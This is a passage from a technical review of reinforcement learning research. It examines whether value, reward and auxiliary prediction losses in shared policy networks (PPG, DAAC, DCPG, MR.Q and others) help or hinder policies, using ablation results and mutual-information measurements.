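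Designers still put success predictors inside policy networks. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a robot policy that took first place in the online round of the LeHome Challenge 2026. The policy has heads that predict success, and all the gradients from these heads flow into the shared layers. The stated reason is that predicting success requires much of the same processing as choosing an action. This is plausible, but when researchers removed a reward or value loss from several other agents to see what it contributed, the results were mixed.

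One such agent is DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment and whose policy reads the model's internal state. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports an experiment that kept the reward predictor but stopped its gradient from changing the model's features. This is a more direct test than deleting the predictor, because the agent can still predict rewards. Scores fell on 22 games, rose on 15 and stayed level on 18. If reward gradients were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Stopping the image-reconstruction gradient lowered scores on 51 of the 55 games, so reconstruction, which hurt A3C in the mazes, was close to essential here.

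MR.Q, which *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced, trains an encoder to predict rewards, the next state's features (the dynamics) and whether the episode ends. As *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the value and policy networks sit on top of this encoder and learn separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), the researchers used MR.Q to steer a simulated spacecraft and switched off the encoder's losses in turn:

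| Losses that train the encoder | Return |
|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics and termination | 10,492 |
| Dynamics and termination | 10,455 |
| Reward and termination | 10,630 |
| None (random features) | 2,987 |

Removing all the encoder losses cut the return by about 70 per cent. Removing only the reward loss made no measurable difference, and neither did removing only the dynamics loss. Either loss, together with the small termination loss, was enough to produce features the policy could use. Comparing only the reward loss with random features would have shown a large gain that someone might have credited to reward information, although the dynamics loss gives the same gain. The simulation gives a useful reward at every step, and the researchers caution that the result might differ where rewards are rare. UNREAL's reward prediction should also matter most in those settings.

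A reward loss may also add little because the critic's loss already trains the network in a similar way. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives this explanation for agents that hunt prey together. Predicting rewards helped them less than predicting other agents' movements, and the reward predictions were highly correlated with the critic.

*MuDreamer* (2024) offers some evidence that value prediction can improve a model's visual features in general. MuDreamer is a relative of DreamerV2 that learns its features without image reconstruction. Removing its value-prediction head made learning less stable and lowered scores. With its value- and action-prediction heads, the model's features also allowed more accurate reconstruction of the image. Value prediction may therefore have helped by keeping more of the scene in the features, not just the parts that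 indicate success.

### Experiments that also measure the features

In 2022, *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* still called the role of auxiliary losses "poorly understood". A few newer experiments measure what information the features contain after training with prediction losses, instead of inferring it from scores.

In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on images showing zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and one count earns a reward. When trained only to predict reward, the encoder separated the images into three rough groups of zero to two, three to five and six to eight objects. Adding a loss for predicting the next image's features produced nine clusters, one for each count. With only the feature-prediction loss, the encoder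 gave every image nearly the same features.

They also prove why the combination works. Suppose that a count of four earns the reward. Images with two and three objects both earn nothing, so a reward predictor can treat them alike. But adding one object to each earns a reward only for the image that had three. If the encoder supports perfect predictions of both rewards and next features, it must represent the two images differently. The same argument applies to any images from which the same actions would eventually lead to different rewards. The features therefore encode distance to the reward even though no loss includes it, and a value estimate could be built on it. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and perfect predictions. The encoder learned from random actions with no policy attached, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy would use the distance.

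In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained policies with PPO and measured their reward and features. In one task, a binary number grows one digit at a time, and the agent earns a reward if the final number is divisible by five. The agent chooses about half of the digits, and the rest are random. To act well, it has to track the current number's remainder when divided by five, which it never sees. Under optimal play, the chance of success depends only on this remainder and the number of digits left, so an agent that encodes both has all the information it needs to estimate that chance.

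Allchin added to each observation a symbol that reveals the remainder one time in ten and is otherwise random. An auxiliary loss trained the network to predict each symbol before seeing it. A linear probe then identified the remainder 47 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common remainder would. With the same symbols but no auxiliary loss, the advantage was 38 points. When the symbols were entirely random, it was 14 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing the symbols, and the rest came from the prediction loss.

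On ordinary episodes, the agent's reward barely reflected this difference. The agent earned 0.93 of the best achievable reward with the auxiliary loss and 0.90 without it. On episodes much longer than those in training, the gap was wider, 0.80 against 0.61, so testing only on ordinary episodes would have missed most of the loss's effect.

The reverse also happened in a task where the digits had to end in 1000. A probe could read the hidden state well, but the agent earned only 41 per cent of the achievable reward. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) found a similar gap in a robot system that plans with a learned model instead of a policy network. In a block-stacking task, success requires the robot's hand to be within 2 centimetres of its target. A linear probe of the model's features located the hand with a typical error of 3.2 centimetres. An auxiliary loss on the hand's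 position cut the error to 0.14 centimetres but didn't raise the success rate. Supervising both the hand and the block raised it from 30 to 35 per cent.

*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) reports the experiment closest to adding a success estimate. SkyNet, built for the card game Skyjo, extends MuZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and searches ahead before each move. It adds heads that predict who will win and how the players will rank. SkyNet won only 36 per cent of its games against plain MuZero after 125 rounds of training, but 75 per cent after 1,000 rounds.

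Haile then fitted linear probes to both agents' features. In SkyNet's features, Haile found a weak trace of the total value of Skyjo's face-down cards, with the probes explaining 8 per cent of the variation for the player's own cards and 17 per cent for the opponent's. MuZero's features showed no such trace. The player's true lead in points is closer to success than the cards are, but for both agents the probes predicted it less accurately than guessing the average would. SkyNet's features might still contain information about success in a form that a linear probe can't read, since its winner head has hidden layers that could extract it.

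It is also unclear how much the new heads contributed, because SkyNet, unlike MuZero, also adds player labels to the features. The probes detected the hidden cards only after this step. The labels contain no information about the cards, so they must have made existing information easier to read. The trained agent also relied on the labels to play well, and lost 81 per cent of its games against the full version when they were switched off. Haile didn't train a version with the heads but without the labels, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

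### When only the critic's loss trains the shared layers

A stop-gradient can keep the policy loss from training the shared layers, so that only the critic's loss trains them. This is common in versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions. SAC's critic takes the features and a proposed action as inputs and estimates the action's value. The policy learns to produce actions with high estimated values, with a bonus for staying somewhat random.

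In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), Yarats, Zhang and colleagues trained SAC agents to control simulated robots from images. The policy and the critic shared convolutional layers, and performance improved considerably when the policy loss was blocked from changing them. The policy loss falls when the critic gives the chosen action a higher value. If this loss can change the shared layers, it also changes the critic, so the loss can fall without the action getting any better.

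*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) uses the same setup, and *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) describes it as standard practice in most later work.

Such a policy can avoid the failure in the assembly-line example because its critic estimates action values. The critic in that example estimated state values, and its smallest sufficient features didn't distinguish good parts from defective ones. An action-value critic has to predict different returns for accepting and rejecting the same part, so its features must include whether the part is good. Yarats and colleagues argue along these lines that the critic's loss gives the shared layers all the information about the task that the policy needs.

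A loss that provides enough information in principle may still not produce good features in practice. When Yarats and colleagues trained the shared layers on the critic's loss alone, the agent scored 366 on a running task, against 836 for an agent that received the robot's true joint positions and speeds. These positions and speeds were hard to recover from the critic-trained features with a linear probe. Adding an image-reconstruction loss made them easy to recover and greatly improved performance. Reconstruction may help here and hurt in Labyrinth because an image of a robot on a plain background is mostly relevant information, while an image of a maze is mostly walls.

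*Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (Yang and Nguyen, 2021) uses the same design for agents with memory. The tasks hide some information from the agent, such as the robot's speed or a target that is visible only at the first step. In the standard version, the policy and each of the two critics have their own LSTM. In RSAC-Share, they share one LSTM, and only the critics' losses train it. The two versions performed about equally well overall. RSAC-Share was less stable on one task and better on another, and it needed about half the recurrent computation.

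RSAC-Share's policy therefore acts well using a memory that only the critics' losses trained, so any information it uses from that memory comes from those losses or from the random initial weights. This information need not include an estimate of success. A critic needs information about the robot's speed and the target's position to predict action values, and the policy could use that information without using the predicted values themselves.

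RSAC-Share's critics also gave higher value estimates than the standard version's. Yang and Nguyen suggest that a policy that reads the critics' own features may be better at finding actions that the critics overrate. The policy would then be using value information, but in a way that doesn't help the agent. Their other explanation is that critics sharing an LSTM tend to make the same errors. This weakens a safeguard against overestimates, in which the training program uses the lower of the two critics' values.

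A shared torso can also work when only the policy loss trains it. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) used a transformer as the shared torso of agents controlling simulated robots. When both losses trained the transformer, the gradients grew to extreme values and performance collapsed. When only the policy loss trained it, the agent did about as well as one with separate networks. A critic can therefore learn useful action values from features that no value loss has trained. But the policy in this method learns by maximising the critic's estimate for its chosen action, so the critic still influences those features indirectly.

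## Experiments that separate the two networks

Unlike the baseline agent in the UNREAL experiments, phasic policy gradient (PPG) trains the policy's layers to predict value only during separate phases. Experiments on PPG and related methods test whether value training disturbs the policy and whether value features help it. These two effects are hard to tell apart in an ordinary shared torso.

### How phasic policy gradient works

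Besides its separate critic, PPG has an extra value head that shares every layer of the policy network except the final linear one. Training alternates between a policy phase and an auxiliary phase. Cobbe and colleagues use the following default settings.

In the policy phase, the agent plays 256 copies of a game for 256 steps each, or about 65,000 steps in total. The training program computes advantages and value targets from these steps, as in PPO. It makes one pass over the steps to update the policy network with the policy loss, and another to update only the critic with the value loss. It then stores the observations and value targets, and the agent plays again with its new policy. The auxiliary phase begins after 32 rounds.

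By then the store holds about 2.1 million steps. The program records how probable the current policy makes each action in every stored observation, and then trains the policy network on a joint loss:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_{\pi}(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

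Here V_π is the extra head's estimate, π_old is the recorded policy, and β is 1. The first term trains the extra head and the layers below it to predict returns. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the action probabilities have moved from the recorded ones. It keeps the agent's behaviour roughly constant while the features change.

If the recorded policy goes right or left at the maze junction with equal probability, and value training shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL term is about 0.02. A value error of 0.2 adds the same amount to the loss. Cobbe and colleagues scale rewards so that returns have a standard deviation of about 1, so this is a fairly strong penalty for a moderate change in behaviour.

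At the start of the auxiliary phase, the policy still matches the recorded one, so the KL term has no gradient. The first update follows the value loss alone, and the KL term only corrects changes that value training has already caused. The KL term also trains the policy head, which can learn to rely less on features that the value loss enlarges. In the earlier two-unit example, the policy head was fixed, so it couldn't do this.

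The program makes six passes over the stored data using the joint loss, and trains the critic on the same data. In each cycle, the policy network takes 256 gradient steps on the policy loss and 3,072 on the joint loss. Most of its updates therefore include a value loss, although that loss is never applied at the same time as the policy loss.

### What the PPG experiments vary

Cobbe and colleagues compared PPG with a carefully tuned version of PPO with a shared torso. According to the conference version, the agents trained and were scored on the full range of Procgen levels, so memorising particular levels would have helped little. PPG learned faster in nearly all 16 games. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) give average normalised scores of 0.75 for PPG and 0.58 for this version of PPO.

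That comparison changes several things at once, because PPG separates the networks, trains more on value, uses a larger store of data and adds the KL penalty. The other experiments test more specific changes.

PPO did best with three passes over each batch of data, but it trains its shared torso with the same number of passes for both the policy and value losses. When Cobbe and colleagues varied only the policy's passes in PPG, a single pass was almost always best or close to it. They infer that PPO benefits from extra passes only because its value function needs them. Having to compromise on the number of passes is a disadvantage of sharing even if the two gradients never conflict.

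**Passes in the auxiliary phase.** PPG's performance generally improved as the number of passes rose from one to about six, then levelled off. Both networks train in this phase, so the gain could come from better policy features or a more accurate critic. Cobbe and colleagues also tried moving the critic's extra training into the policy phase, and PPG did only slightly worse, which shows that the timing of the critic's training matters little. To measure the benefit of the features, they would have had to change the policy network's value training while keeping the critic's training fixed.

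Cobbe and colleagues tested PPG with intervals of 2 to 32 rounds between auxiliary phases and found that it did worse when the phases were frequent. They suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy. However, shortening the interval from 32 rounds to 2 also reduces the stored data from 2.1 million steps to about 131,000, so each phase trains on less varied data.

The single-network version of PPG, which uses a stop-gradient on the value loss during the policy phase, did almost as well as the two-network version and took about half the training time. Most of PPG's advantage over PPO therefore doesn't depend on a second network.

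### Does value training disturb the policy?

The single-network version comes closest of these experiments to testing interference, because its policy and value heads share a torso as they do in PPO. But it also does more value training than PPO, on more varied data and with a KL penalty, so separating the two losses may not account for all of its better results.

*PPG Reloaded* (2023) examined these differences on all 16 Procgen games. It found that PPG can perform just as well with frequent auxiliary phases and little reuse of value data, as long as the policy penalty stays equally strong and the data equally varied. This weakens the evidence that frequent auxiliary phases are harmful in themselves, since Cobbe and colleagues' experiment also reduced the variety of the data. But the importance of the penalty is evidence of interference, because the penalty would be little needed if value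 training didn't change the policy's behaviour.

Aitchison and Sweetser demonstrate interference more directly in a problem without an agent. They trained networks to learn sin(5x) and cos(5x) from noisy examples, comparing one shared network with two separate networks that had the same total number of parameters. As they added noise to the sine examples, the shared network eventually became worse at predicting the cosine, while the separate networks didn't. The effect did not appear in shallower networks.

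Aitchison and Sweetser then measured gradient noise on three Atari games. For a single example, the noise in the policy gradient was about 220 times as large as the true gradient, compared with 17.5 times for the value loss. In a shared torso, noise from the policy loss could therefore harm value learning, the reverse of the effect Cobbe and colleagues had in mind. Because Aitchison and Sweetser measured the noise in separate networks, the results give a reason to expect harm in a shared torso but don't measure that harm.

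### Do value features help the policy?

Aitchison and Sweetser's agent, DNA (dual network architecture), also has a separate critic and a policy network with an extra value head. After each round of play, the extra head learns to reproduce the critic's estimates, while a KL penalty limits changes to the policy. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs. Unlike PPG, DNA uses only the latest data for this step.

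They tested versions of DNA on five Atari games, which together give a good indication of the median score over the full set of 57:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full DNA | 252 |
| No distillation | 226 |
| Same mini-batch size for every loss | 195 |
| Same return estimator for the policy and the critic | 191 |
| Basic PPO with a shared network | 81 |

(A mini-batch is the set of examples averaged for one gradient step.)

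The first two rows are the most useful comparison, because without distillation no value loss trains the policy network. Removing distillation lowered the score by 10 per cent, so the value training appears to help, but less than the changes to the mini-batches and return estimates. The version without distillation still scored almost three times as high as basic PPO, which shows that a policy can learn useful features from images without any value gradient. This gap doesn't measure the benefit of separation, because basic PPO also lacks DNA's other improvements.

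Even the 10 per cent may not come from value information. In a test with one run on three Atari games, Aitchison and Sweetser also tried a random projection to 16 numbers as the distillation target. It worked better than no distillation, although the critic's value estimates worked best. Perhaps any steady target helps the policy's noisy training. But Aitchison and Sweetser don't specify what they projected, and a projection of the critic's features would still contain value information.

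Training the policy network to directly copy the critic's features worked worse than no distillation. If the policy only needed the features the critic had learned, copying them should have helped.

Garcin and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the policy benefits from value information in particular. They repeated *PPG Reloaded*'s test of data variety, keeping the number of gradient updates equal, and found that value training improved performance only when the auxiliary batches were large and varied. Similarly, training the policy's features to predict the environment's dynamics tended to help PPG, which uses large batches in its auxiliary phase, but not PPO. They suggest that the policy benefits from information that holds across levels, whether or not it concerns value.

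### Value training and memorised levels

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that value features can help a policy memorise its training levels, as the assembly line example illustrated.

The main example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent must reach a goal that always lies to its right. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The agent should move right in both. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so the black level has the higher starting value. Because the agent can't see how long a level is, it can predict this difference only by recognising the level, for example from its background.

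PPO trained on 200 levels did predict a higher value for the black level, but the example makes the incentive to memorise level lengths look larger than it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and with the discount factor of 0.999 that Raileanu and Fergus use, the two starting values are about 9.8 and 9.5 if the agent always succeeds. PPO averaged 7.3 on the Ninja training levels, which implies that it failed in about a quarter of episodes. Remembering which levels it usually fails would therefore reduce the value error far more than remembering how long each level is.

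Raileanu and Fergus also tracked PPO's value estimates over the course of a Ninja level. When the agent had trained on 200 levels, the estimates rose almost linearly as it neared the goal, even though it could see only part of the level. This pattern disappeared when the agent had trained on 10,000 levels. The result supports their claim that the agent had memorised how much of the level remained, but it doesn't show that the policy used this information.

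Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels and had larger value errors. They take this as evidence that fitting values closely harms generalisation. However, the number of levels could explain both results, because more levels are harder to memorise and also give the policy a wider range of examples to learn from. An agent with separate networks might well show the same correlation, in which case sharing couldn't be the cause.

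### Predicting advantages instead of values

To avoid the problem, Raileanu and Fergus built decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC). It has a separate critic and an extra head on the policy network that predicts the advantage of the chosen action. In the two Ninja levels, moving right can have the same advantage even though the starting values differ, so predicting the advantage depends less on identifying the level.

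They compared DAAC with three related agents:

| Agent | Networks | Losses that train the policy's torso |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Shared | Policy and value |
| AAC | Shared | Policy, value and advantage |
| DVAC | Separate | Policy and value |
| DAAC | Separate | Policy and advantage |

DAAC did better than the other three agents on most of the 16 games, on both training and new levels. The agents did about equally well on CaveFlyer and Maze. AAC's lower scores suggest that adding an advantage loss isn't enough if the value loss still trains the same layers.

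The comparison between DAAC and DVAC (decoupled value actor-critic) is the most informative, because both have a separate critic and differ only in what the extra head predicts. DAAC's better scores on new levels fit the memorisation argument. But DAAC also scored better on the training levels, where memorisation should do little harm, so value training may hurt DVAC in another way. DVAC applies the value loss at the same time as the policy loss, without PPG's KL penalty or large store of data. Given *PPG Reloaded*'s results, DVAC might do badly for these reasons even if it memorised nothing.

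Raileanu and Fergus's final agent, invariant decoupled advantage actor-critic (IDAAC), is also trained to keep its policy's features from encoding how far it has progressed through a level. A small network, the discriminator, receives these features for two observations from the same episode and learns to predict which came first. The policy's torso learns to make the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible. This added little on Procgen, where IDAAC scored 163.7 on new levels and DAAC 162.3, with standard deviations of about 6.

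Both methods also did better than PPO and PPG on simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background. Each episode used a randomly chosen video, so the video had no effect on the correct action. This result fits the idea that value training can make a network rely on irrelevant backgrounds.

### Conflicting scores on new levels

Raileanu and Fergus compared their agents with PPG after training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* later repeated the comparison with the same number of levels and steps. The table gives average scores relative to PPO, which counts as 100 on both training levels and new ones:

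| Agent | Training levels, original | New levels, original | Training levels, repeat | New levels, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 136.7 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 104.4 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 99.7 | 129.9 |

PPG's score is measured relative to PPO's, and it is higher on new levels than on training levels because PPO does so much worse on new levels. This doesn't mean that PPG played the new levels better than the training levels.

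In the original comparison, PPG did best on the training levels and IDAAC did best on new ones. The memorisation argument predicts this, because PPG trains its policy network with a value loss and IDAAC doesn't. But PPG improved on PPO by a larger percentage on new levels than on training levels, so heavy value training doesn't necessarily make a policy generalise worse than one in an ordinary shared network.

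In the repeat, PPG scored higher than DAAC on new levels, reversing the original order. It used one group of settings, recommended by Raileanu and Fergus, for every game. The paper reports that reproducing their original scores required different settings for different games, but Raileanu and Fergus's appendix describes a single group of settings for all of Procgen. Much of the difference between the two comparisons comes from one game, Plunder, where DAAC scored 20.7 on new levels in the original and 5.6 in the repeat, while PPG scored 14.3 and 13.7. Whether predicting advantages generalises better than PPG's value training therefore depends on tuning, and a few games strongly affect the average.

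### Delaying the value training

The paper that repeated the comparison also introduced delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), which uses a single network with a policy head and a value head. During the policy phase, it trains the policy and penalises changes in the value head's outputs. During the auxiliary phase, it trains the value head on a large store of data and penalises changes in the policy. The value estimates therefore lag behind the improving policy and are usually too low early in training.

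DCPG scored 184.5 on new levels, compared with PPG's 160.3. Its delayed value head is used both to train features and to calculate advantages, so improvements in either could explain the higher score. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers added a separate critic, trained as in PPG, and used it only to calculate advantages. The delayed value head then only trained features. This version scored 174.4, so more than half of the improvement remained.

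In this comparison, the agent that generalised best used a value loss to also train its policy's torso. This is evidence against a general rule that value training makes policies memorise levels. The timing of the value training and the variety of its data seem to matter more.

The paper offers a possible reason why data matters. It measured whether reducing the value error for one observation would also tend to reduce it for others. In most games, this effect weakened as PPG trained on more levels, up to 200. Because the total amount of play was fixed, each added level left less data for the others, and the critic may have memorised separate answers instead of learning a general rule. In 12 of the 16 games, improvements carried over between observations better in DCPG than in PPG. However, the measurement can't fully distinguish a critic that memorises from one that correctly treats different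 levels differently.

### The conflict over fully separate PPO

The simplest test of whether a policy needs value training is to give PPO two separate networks and no extra head. Cobbe and colleagues found that this performed much worse than sharing a network. Raileanu and Fergus write that the agent showed no sign of progress on many of the games, and they added the advantage head to DAAC for this reason.

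Garcin and colleagues found that their PPO agents scored better with separate networks than with a shared one, both on training levels and on new ones. The extra parameters don't explain the difference, since separate networks still did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters. The paper's introduction cites Cobbe and colleagues for the finding that full separation helps, but Cobbe and colleagues' improvement came from PPG, which still trains the policy network to predict value.

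The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Cobbe and colleagues | Garcin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, compared with sharing | Much worse | Better |
| Procgen difficulty | Hard | Easy |
| Training levels | Full range | 200 |
| Steps of play | 100 million | 25 million |
| Steps in each batch | About 65,000 | About 16,000 |
| Passes with a shared network | 3 for both losses | 3 for both losses |
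| Passes with separate networks | Not stated | 1 for the policy, 9 for the critic |

The number of passes seems unlikely to explain why Cobbe and colleagues' separate networks made no progress at all on many games. Garcin and colleagues used one policy pass and nine critic passes, the numbers Raileanu and Fergus had chosen for DAAC after a search. If Cobbe and colleagues kept PPO's three passes for both networks, their separate critic received only a third as many. But their shared PPO learned well with three passes.

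The difficulty of the levels may matter more. Raileanu and Fergus point out that the policy loss gives a sparse and noisy signal, while the value loss gives a denser one. On hard levels, an untrained agent may rarely do well enough for its network to learn useful features from the policy loss alone. Easy levels would provide useful feedback earlier. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tests it.

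Differences in code may also contribute. CleanRL's *Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG)*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, says that reproducing PPG's results required details found in the original code but not in the paper. Such details could affect the separate-network comparison.

Garcin and colleagues' result also raises doubts about whether DAAC's advantage head improves performance. Their PPO with separate networks already trained each network for the same number of passes as DAAC, and adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. DAAC's improvement over PPO may therefore come mostly from separating the networks and training the critic more.

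But Garcin and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing either, because the separate critic made three times as many training passes as the shared one. Separate networks have the practical advantage of allowing this extra critic training without extra policy updates, but that provides little evidence about whether value features help or hurt the policy.

To help settle the conflict, researchers could train Garcin and colleagues' separate PPO, which uses one policy pass and nine critic passes, on hard levels from the full range. If it still failed to learn, the number of passes couldn't be the main explanation, and there would be much stronger evidence that a policy sometimes needs value training to learn useful features. If it learned well, the training settings would seem a more likely cause of Cobbe and colleagues' poor result.

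## Measurements of what policy and critic networks encode

Garcin and colleagues, whose PPO agents scored better with separate networks, also estimated how much information each network's features carried about the state value and three other quantities. They estimated that the policy's features held 37 per cent more value information when trained without a value loss, the surprising result cited at the start of the report.

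### Estimating information from neighbouring samples

The estimates are of mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty used earlier to describe level identity. Suppose an agent's future return is equally likely to be high or low, which is one bit of uncertainty. A feature that always matches the return removes all of that uncertainty and so carries 1 bit of mutual information. A feature that matches the return 80 per cent of the time carries 0.28 bits, and an unrelated feature carries none. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, points out that mutual information detects any kind of relationship, so it also counts information that a linear probe would miss.

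After training, Garcin and colleagues ran each Procgen agent for about 65,000 more steps on its training levels and drew 4,096 of those steps at random. For each one they recorded the observation, the torso's features, the action, the level, and the discounted rewards the agent went on to collect. "Value" here means the return the agent received, including the effects of chance, rather than the critic's estimate.

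Calculating mutual information exactly requires probabilities that nobody knows, so they used a nearest-neighbour estimator. For each sampled step, it finds the third-closest other step, where two steps are close only if both their features and their returns are close. It takes the distance to that neighbour as a radius. It then counts how many steps lie within the radius when only the features matter (N_Z), and how many when only the returns matter (N_V). If similar features go with similar returns, both counts stay small. If the two are unrelated, many steps with similar features have quite different returns, and the counts are large. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, give the standard formula, which for three neighbours is

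$$\hat I(Z;V)=\psi(3)+\psi(n)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\psi(N_{Z,i}+1)+\psi(N_{V,i}+1)\big].$$

Here n is the number of sampled steps, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With 4,096 steps, counts of about 100 each give an estimate near zero, and counts of 50 each give about 2 bits.

Levels and actions are categories, so the distance between two of them is undefined. Ross's version of the estimator sets the radius to the distance to the third-closest step from the same level, then counts the steps from all levels within that radius. If the features identify the level, few of the counted steps come from other levels.

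### What changes when PPO's networks are separate

Besides value information, I(Z; V), and level information, I(Z; L), Garcin and colleagues estimated two quantities that concern successive steps. Action information, I((Z, Z′); A), measures how well the features before and after a step identify the action taken. Successive-state information, I(Z; Z′), measures how much the features at one step reveal about the features at the next. The table gives the changes relative to PPO with a shared torso:

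| Information about | Separate policy network | Separate critic network |
|---|---|---|
| State value | +37% | +41% |
| Game level | −20% | +35% |
| Action taken | +23% | −48% |
| Successive states | −96% | +324% |

In three of the four rows, the two networks changed in opposite directions. The policy network gained information about actions and lost information about which level it was in and how one state leads to the next, while the critic did the reverse. This is roughly what we would expect from the assembly-line example, where the policy needs only the correct action, but the critic needs the number of parts left, which varies by level and counts down predictably.

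Information about value is the exception, because it rose by nearly the same amount in both networks. The theory that each network keeps only what its own output requires doesn't predict the increase in the policy network.

Garcin and colleagues also prove that features with the maximum possible action information and successive-state information have the Markov property, at least under the policy that collected the data. This means that the next features depend only on the current features and the action. Each network gained one of the two kinds of information and lost the other, and the sum of the two didn't correlate with scores. Neither network seems to benefit from features that are sufficient to simulate the game.

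According to the paper's upper bound on the drop in return, the fall in level information should help the policy on new levels, though perhaps only slightly. The bound grows with the square root of the level information, so a 20 per cent reduction in that information lowers the bound by only about 11 per cent.

### Where the extra value information comes from

In separate PPO, the critic can affect the policy network only through the advantages. Garcin and colleagues consider two ways this could increase the value information in the policy network. The advantages might change the agent's behavior so that its observations reveal more about its return, which would give the policy network more value information to encode. Alternatively, training on the advantages might transfer what the critic has learned to the policy network, making it better at extracting value information from the same observations.

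In the maze, behaviour alone can change how much information an observation carries about the return. Suppose the goal is 3 or 13 steps away, with equal probability, and the agent can see which. If it always walks straight to the goal, its return is 8.1 or 2.8, and seeing the distance removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the return. If it gets lost half the time, and earns nothing when it does, the distance still helps to predict the return. But the observation now carries only 0.5 bits about it, although the maze and the way the network processes it are the same.

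To distinguish the explanations, Garcin and colleagues divided the value information in the features by the value information in the observations O, and called the result compression efficiency:

$$C(Z;V)=\min\left(\frac{I(Z;V)}{I(O;V)},\,1\right).$$

If the agent only sees more informative observations, the numerator and denominator rise together and C stays the same. If the policy network gets better at extracting value information, C rises. The averages for PPO, in per cent and with standard errors, were:

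| Share of the observation's information that the features keep | Shared torso | Separate policy | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 89.3 ± 2 | 90.1 ± 4 | 93.7 ± 3 |
| Game level | 65.2 ± 3 | 52.3 ± 3 | 88.4 ± 2 |

The policy network kept almost the same share of the value information in its observations, so most of the 37 per cent increase must come from observations that contain more of it. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the result appears to rule out a transfer of knowledge, at least in PPO. The game chooses the levels, so the observations carry about the same level information whatever the agent does. The policy's level information and its share of what the observations carry both fell by 20 per cent, which means that separation made the policy network keep less of the level information it receives.

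In the value row, the policy network, trained without a value loss, kept almost as large a share of the value information as the critic, which was trained only on a value loss. This strengthens the earlier point that value information in a policy is poor evidence that the policy was trained with a value loss.

But the nearly equal percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Given the standard errors, the real change could be anywhere from a fall of roughly 8 percentage points to a rise of roughly 10, so better extraction could still account for more than a quarter of the increase. Garcin and colleagues also capped the ratio at 1, because the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in high-dimensional observations (a Procgen image consists of 12,288 numbers). A ratio above 1 must be an estimation error, since no function of an observation can hold more information about value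 than the observation itself. For action information, the separate policy's average is 99.9 per cent with a standard error that rounds to zero, which suggests that nearly every run reached the cap. The average shares for value information are near 90 per cent, so many runs probably reached the cap there too, and it would hide any improvement among them.

Another of their results fits the data explanation less well. In one experiment, they added an auxiliary loss called MICo to the critic only. MICo arranges features so that the distances between them reflect differences in state value. The policy network's share of level information still rose from 52.3 to 60.4 per cent, a change they mark as statistically significant. The observations carried about as much level information as before, so the policy network must have extracted more of it. This could be a transfer from the critic, but a policy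 that trains on different data might also come to rely more on recognising levels. Since the paper makes many such comparisons, one significant result could also be chance.

### Does the critic steer the agent?

Garcin and colleagues argue that the critic biases the policy towards collecting data that suits the critic's objective. They report that adding MICo to the critic usually increased the value and successive-state information in the observations, and that adding a dynamics-prediction loss to the critic increased the action information. Neither loss was applied to the policy network, so the critic can influence what the agent observes.

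It is less clear that this influence explains the 37 per cent. Separate PPO also played better than shared PPO, and a more reliable agent has a more predictable return, as in the maze, so the extra value information might be a by-product of competence. The number of training passes also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. The MICo result is evidence that competence isn't the whole explanation, because applying MICo to the critic lowered scores but still tended to make the observations more informative about value.

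Garcin and colleagues attribute the bias to the critic's role as a baseline, but subtracting a state value from the return leaves the expected policy update unchanged. A systematic bias would have to come from the critic's value estimates for later states, which stand in for rewards the agent hasn't yet collected, or from side effects of noise in finite batches.

### Value training on varied data

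The compression-efficiency test can't show whether knowledge passes through the advantages in PPG, because PPG's auxiliary phase already trains the policy network to predict value. PPG's policy kept 94.1 per cent of the value information with separate networks and 85.9 per cent with a shared one. For DCPG, the figures were 92.3 per cent with separate networks and 95.4 per cent with a shared one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

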